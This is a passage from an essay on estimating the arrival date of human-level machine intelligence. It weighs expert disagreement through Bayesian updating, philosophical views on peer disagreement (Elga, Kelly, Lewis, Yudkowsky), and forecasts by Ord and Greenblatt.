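The choice of 0.5 as the power has no theoretical basis. In the example of the reader who first saw fast progress, the correct power would have been about 0.2, because 1.8 to the power of 0.2 is about 1.1. A power also can't reverse the direction of an update, which shared evidence sometimes should do. It is best to treat the power as a reminder to update less, and to try several values.

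The discount is only for evidence the reader shares with the experts. The tables give the probability of a pattern across the whole group, so they should already account for experts who copy each other. Lowering the power further because of copying would correct for it twice.

### Which input matters most

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their values in the weak-tracking case with a power of 0.5, which gave 22%. When the prior for the early hypothesis changes, the middle and late hypotheses split the remaining probability in the same ratio as before. The ranges are invented, but a reasonable person could hold any value in them.

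| Input | Range | Posterior for the early hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for the early hypothesis | 10% to 30% | 11% to 33% |
| Likelihood of a split if HLMI is early | 0.28 to 0.70 | 17% to 24% |
| Likelihood of a split if HLMI is late | 0.20 to 0.55 | 24% to 20% |
| Power | 0 to 1 | 20% to 24% |

The prior matters far more than anything else. A reader will probably gain more from a week studying AI itself, which improves her prior, than from a week refining her likelihoods for a split in expert opinion. The most important input about opinion is the probability that researchers would still disagree if HLMI were close, since it determines whether their disagreement raises or lowers the probability of the early hypothesis.

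The power matters more when the evidence is stronger. In an earlier invented example, agreement on an early date among people with access to unreleased systems raised the probability of the early hypothesis from 20% to 48%. With a power of 0.5, it would rise only to 33%. A reader should therefore think hardest about how much of an opinion's basis she already knew when the opinion seems to justify a large update.

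The calculation hardly affects someone who starts with a strong view. A reader whose priors are 90% early, 7% middle and 3% late would end at 91% early under weak tracking and 87% under strong tracking. Bayes' rule takes her prior as given, so the calculation can't settle whether she should be so confident when people who know just as much give early arrival 10%. Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement, and they have proposed very different answers.

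### Equal weight to peers

By Elga's definition, you count someone as a peer on a question if you think the two of you are equally likely to be right when you disagree. His equal weight view is that you should then give their conclusion the same weight as your own.

Elga's main argument concerns two friends who watch a long series of horse races without learning the official results. They consider each other equally good judges. Suppose one of them is entitled to be 70% confident that she is right whenever they disagree about which of two horses won. After 20 disagreements, she could be about 95% sure that she had been right more often than her friend, which would be evidence that she was the better judge. Elga considers this absurd, because her only grounds would be that they disagreed and that she assumed her friend had made most of the mistakes.

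Equal weight doesn't always mean splitting the difference. In a case from Christensen, two friends divide the bill for a modest dinner, and one calculates $28 each and the other $280. The first friend should clearly trust her own answer more. Elga's rule can explain this because it takes into account the circumstances of the disagreement. Before doing the sum, she would have said that if her friend's answer looked absurd, he would probably be the one who was wrong.

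The equal weight view is hard to turn into a general formula. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, find that several obvious ways of stating it in terms of probabilities are untenable. *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) adds that, in Elga's framework, a person can reach different conclusions depending on whether they give weight to a peer's opinion before or after taking in other evidence.

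The main difficulty is that when many peers disagree with each other, the equal weight view seems to require people to suspend judgement on almost every controversial question. Elga replies that we have fewer peers than we think. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable as herself about abortion. If Ann sets aside her views on all the related questions, she has too little left to judge how reliable Beth is.

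Disagreements about AI timelines are similar in some ways. An expert who expects HLMI by 2031 may think a sceptic is also wrong about what benchmarks measure and how far language models can improve. She then has no reason to treat him as a peer, and he can dismiss her on the same grounds. Elga denies that his view implies people should listen only to their own side. He says everyone should consider opposing arguments with an open mind, and that on his view people should still defer much more than most do.

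Forecasting records give AI experts some common ground that Ann and Beth lack, because both camps can check who was right about last year's models. A newcomer with no settled opinion on the related questions also has no basis for excluding either camp, so for them equal weight comes close to averaging the two.

### Standing by one's own reasoning

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view as a general rule. He defends a "total evidence view", on which a person should believe what all their evidence supports, including both the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees. He accepts that splitting the difference looks right in simple cases. If your thermometer reads 68 degrees and someone else's equally reliable one reads 72, it would be unreasonable to trust your reading just because the thermometer is yours.

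One of Kelly's arguments is that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one level of confidence. Suppose you are 70% confident of something, a colleague with the same evidence is slightly less confident, and each of you recognises that the other is being reasonable. It's hard to see why either of you must change. A supporter of equal weight who insists that you must would have to say that any body of evidence justifies exactly one level of confidence. Kelly notes that most Bayesians reject this, even those who place strict limits on reasonable priors.

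This argument is convincing for small differences between AI forecasts. Nobody can show that the public evidence supports a 20% chance of HLMI by the end of 2031 rather than 17%, so two people with those estimates can reasonably keep them. The argument is much less convincing when one person says 5% and another says 80%.

For larger differences, the best argument for standing firm is that one side may have assessed the original evidence correctly while the other made a mistake, in which case averaging gives the mistake as much influence as the correct assessment. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* favours something close to equal weight, but it calls Kelly's challenge ingenious and explains that some evidence can favour one peer over the other. In an earlier paper, which Elga quotes, Kelly wrote that how reasonable each person is typically depends on who has in fact evaluated the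 evidence correctly.

But people who have misjudged the evidence usually don't know it. When several camps of AI experts disagree, each can believe that it has reasoned correctly and that Kelly's view therefore permits it to keep its estimate, though at most one camp is right about the date. Elga adds that even the friend who is the better judge of horse races can't learn this just by comparing her answers with the other friend's.

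### Strong modesty

Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, goes further than Elga. He argues that in virtually all cases a person's own conviction should count for no more than that of one other peer, and that people who know more should count for more. An amateur's reading of the evidence should therefore barely affect their final belief.

Lewis asks us to imagine Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They discuss a particular tree at length, and Adam still gives an 80% chance that it is an oak, while Beatrice gives 40%. Oliver, an outsider who knows nothing about trees, should say 60%. If Adam and Beatrice have similar disagreements about ten thousand trees, Oliver will do better by averaging their estimates than by favouring either of them. Adam and Beatrice know everything Oliver knows about their reliability, so Lewis thinks they should say 60% too.

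Lewis argues that Adam's 80% already takes into account what he knows about leaves and bark, so averaging it with Beatrice's estimate doesn't throw that knowledge away. If Adam takes the average and then moves back towards 80% because of the leaf shapes, he counts the leaf shapes twice.

Lewis also has a test for people who think they have found an argument the experts missed. They should predict what experts would believe after hearing it, and then publish it. If the experts change their minds, the argument was as strong as it seemed, but if they barely react, its author should become less confident.

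Modesty gives less guidance when experts disagree. Lewis says an outsider who sees several camps of equally able experts should have little confidence in any of their answers, and that a few months of private study should hardly change this. He thinks an outsider has little hope of doing better than the experts if the area is too divided or biased for anyone to tell which of them are more reliable.

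Choosing the experts is also difficult. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have said that a vastly more powerful bomb was impossible, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was feasible. A reader could get different dates for HLMI by deferring to AI researchers, economists or forecasters. Lewis suggests checking whether members of one group change their minds after talking to the other, or whether a third party with access to both has sided with one. But he admits that the more a reader investigates which group to trust, the closer she comes to judging the question herself.

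Another objection is that anyone who follows strong modesty should reject it, since few philosophers accept it. Lewis concedes this and makes an exception for beliefs about modesty itself. He calls the exception inelegant, but points out that other theories of how to form beliefs have similar problems when people use them to decide whether to accept those same theories.

### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

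In 2017 Yudkowsky argued against modesty as a general rule. He thinks people may examine the particular reasons an institution or profession might be getting something wrong, and sometimes conclude that they know better. They should then check that conclusion against what happens and revise it in either direction. His example is a person who believes they can describe a better monetary policy than the Bank of Japan's.

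The best argument for this approach is that experts differ in reliability for reasons a reader can often identify. Giving every expert equal weight ignores whether they had time to study the question, lose anything by being wrong, or get feedback. Yudkowsky makes this kind of argument when he says that most AI researchers won't see AGI coming. He also thinks modesty would require people to take claims such as the existence of God more seriously than they should. Lewis accepts that consequence and gives God's existence a probability of about 10%.

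When experts disagree, each camp can explain why the others are wrong. People who expect HLMI soon can say that academics are protecting their reputations, and sceptics can say that companies need investors. Lewis observes that most cranks also have a story about why the mainstream rejects them. He thinks anyone who finds a flaw in the experts still has to answer "How are you better?", because amateurs may have the same biases and less knowledge. It seems to him that even people known for successful dissent are wrong more often than not, although they do better than chance.

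Yudkowsky's advice works best where results come quickly. A person who disagrees with a central bank can check predictions against the economy within a few years, but nobody can check a forecast of HLMI in 2060 that soon. A reader who follows the advice should therefore rely most on the parts of her reasoning that lead to predictions for the next year or two.

The four positions differ more on how an expert should treat rival experts than on how a newcomer should treat AI experts. A newcomer can't claim to have evaluated the evidence better than the specialists on both sides, so under both equal weight and strong modesty, they should consider a wide range of dates plausible. Kelly and Yudkowsky would allow more confidence only to someone who had studied the evidence and had good reasons for that confidence.

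### Whether a blended probability misleads action

A commenter on Trammell's essay about disagreement objected that blending your own view with other people's leads to bad decisions. Suppose you think a new plan has a 90% chance of working and would earn $1,000 if it did. Experts give it a 10% chance and think it would earn only $100. If you trust the experts as much as yourself, your blended view is a 50% chance of earning $550, so the plan seems to be worth $275.

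The plan, though, is worth $900 under your own view and $10 under the experts' view, for an average of $455. The first calculation goes wrong because success is both more likely and more valuable under your view. The commenter therefore said that nobody should use blended probabilities to choose actions without great care.

Trammell replied that the chance of success and the value of success are often correlated even when nobody is deferring to anyone. He gave the example of an object sticking out of the ground that could be a treasure chest or a boulder. The chest may be easier to dig up, and only the chest is worth having.

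Suppose there is a 10% chance that a buried object is a chest worth $1,000, and otherwise it is a worthless boulder. If it's a chest, you have an 80% chance of digging it up; if it's a boulder, you have a 10% chance. Digging is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × $1,000, or $80. Multiplying your overall chance of success, 17%, by the object's average value, $100, would give you only $17. You get the right answer by considering each possibility separately, and all the probabilities can take other people's opinions into account.

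The same method solves the commenter's example. If you give each view a 50% chance of being right, the plan is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × $1,000 plus 0.5 × 0.1 × $100, which is $455. The example therefore shows a mistake in the arithmetic, not a fault in blended probabilities. The commenter was not persuaded and still denied that blended probabilities are correct. The example is nevertheless a useful warning against reducing several views of AI to one date. An organisation planning for HLMI should work out what each action would achieve under each hypothesis before averaging the results.

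Another reader of the essay pointed out that unpopular plans aren't always more valuable when they succeed. A pilot who tries a landing technique that 99% of pilots consider unreasonable may gain very little if it works and lose everything if it doesn't.

Low confidence in any one date also doesn't justify waiting for experts to agree. Karnofsky argues that if people ignored every hypothesis that lacked a strong consensus, no true but unusual idea could gain acceptance. He compares the situation to one in which greenhouse gas emissions had recently begun to rise and climate science didn't exist yet. It would be a mistake to wait decades for the field to develop before reducing emissions.

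### Ord's argument for broad timelines

In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people should respond to lasting disagreement among experts with a broad distribution over dates. He reasoned that because so many intelligent and informed people disagree, anyone with a narrow range must think their peers are very unlikely to see things more clearly than they do, even though a peer should do so about half the time. His second reason was that many of the experts have broad distributions themselves.

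One of Ord's examples was Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of reaching the milestone by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own forecast was for AI powerful enough to take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and able to double the rate of scientific progress. His median was 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

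Ord's first reason applies mainly to people who start with a narrow range. The reader in the running example already spreads her probability widely, so learning that researchers disagree changes her estimates by only a few points. But the reader who began with 90% on early arrival should take his argument seriously. If she thinks that people who put 10% on early arrival are as likely to be right as she is, averaging the two views would bring her down to 50%. The likelihood tables can't produce this change because they don't represent doubts about her own reasoning.

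A broad distribution can have more than one peak. If half the experts are confident of a date near 2030 and the other half of a date near 2060, the average of their probability distributions has a peak near each date and gives little probability to 2045. Ord also warns against using uncertainty to justify choosing whichever plausible date one likes, since a sensible plan has to allow for all of them.

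### A wider distribution or a later one

In a comment on Ord's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that timelines should be broad but said that deferring to other experts barely lengthened his own. He gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. Deferring made his distribution somewhat wider and its median somewhat later, but also raised his probability of very short timelines.

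These changes can occur together because widening a distribution is different from moving it later. The table below uses invented numbers. It starts with a bell curve centred on mid-2039 with a standard deviation of 6 years, then doubles the width, moves the centre 6 years later, or does both.

| Forecast | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11% | 79% | 11% |
| Twice as wide | 27% | 47% | 27% |
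| 6 years later | 1% | 59% | 40% |
| Twice as wide and 6 years later | 13% | 42% | 45% |

Widening the forecast more than doubles the probability of early arrival, while moving it later nearly eliminates it. Doing both leaves early arrival slightly more probable than before, even though the median is 6 years later. Someone who hears only that a forecaster's median has moved to 2045 could easily conclude that the forecaster now worries less about HLMI in the next few years.

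Disagreement by itself is a reason to widen a forecast, but it justifies moving the centre only if most of the other experts' dates fall on the same side of one's own.

Greenblatt finds it hard to say exactly how much he defers, because he formed his views by talking to many different people. He usually reports probabilities close to his independent impression to avoid contributing to a cascade.
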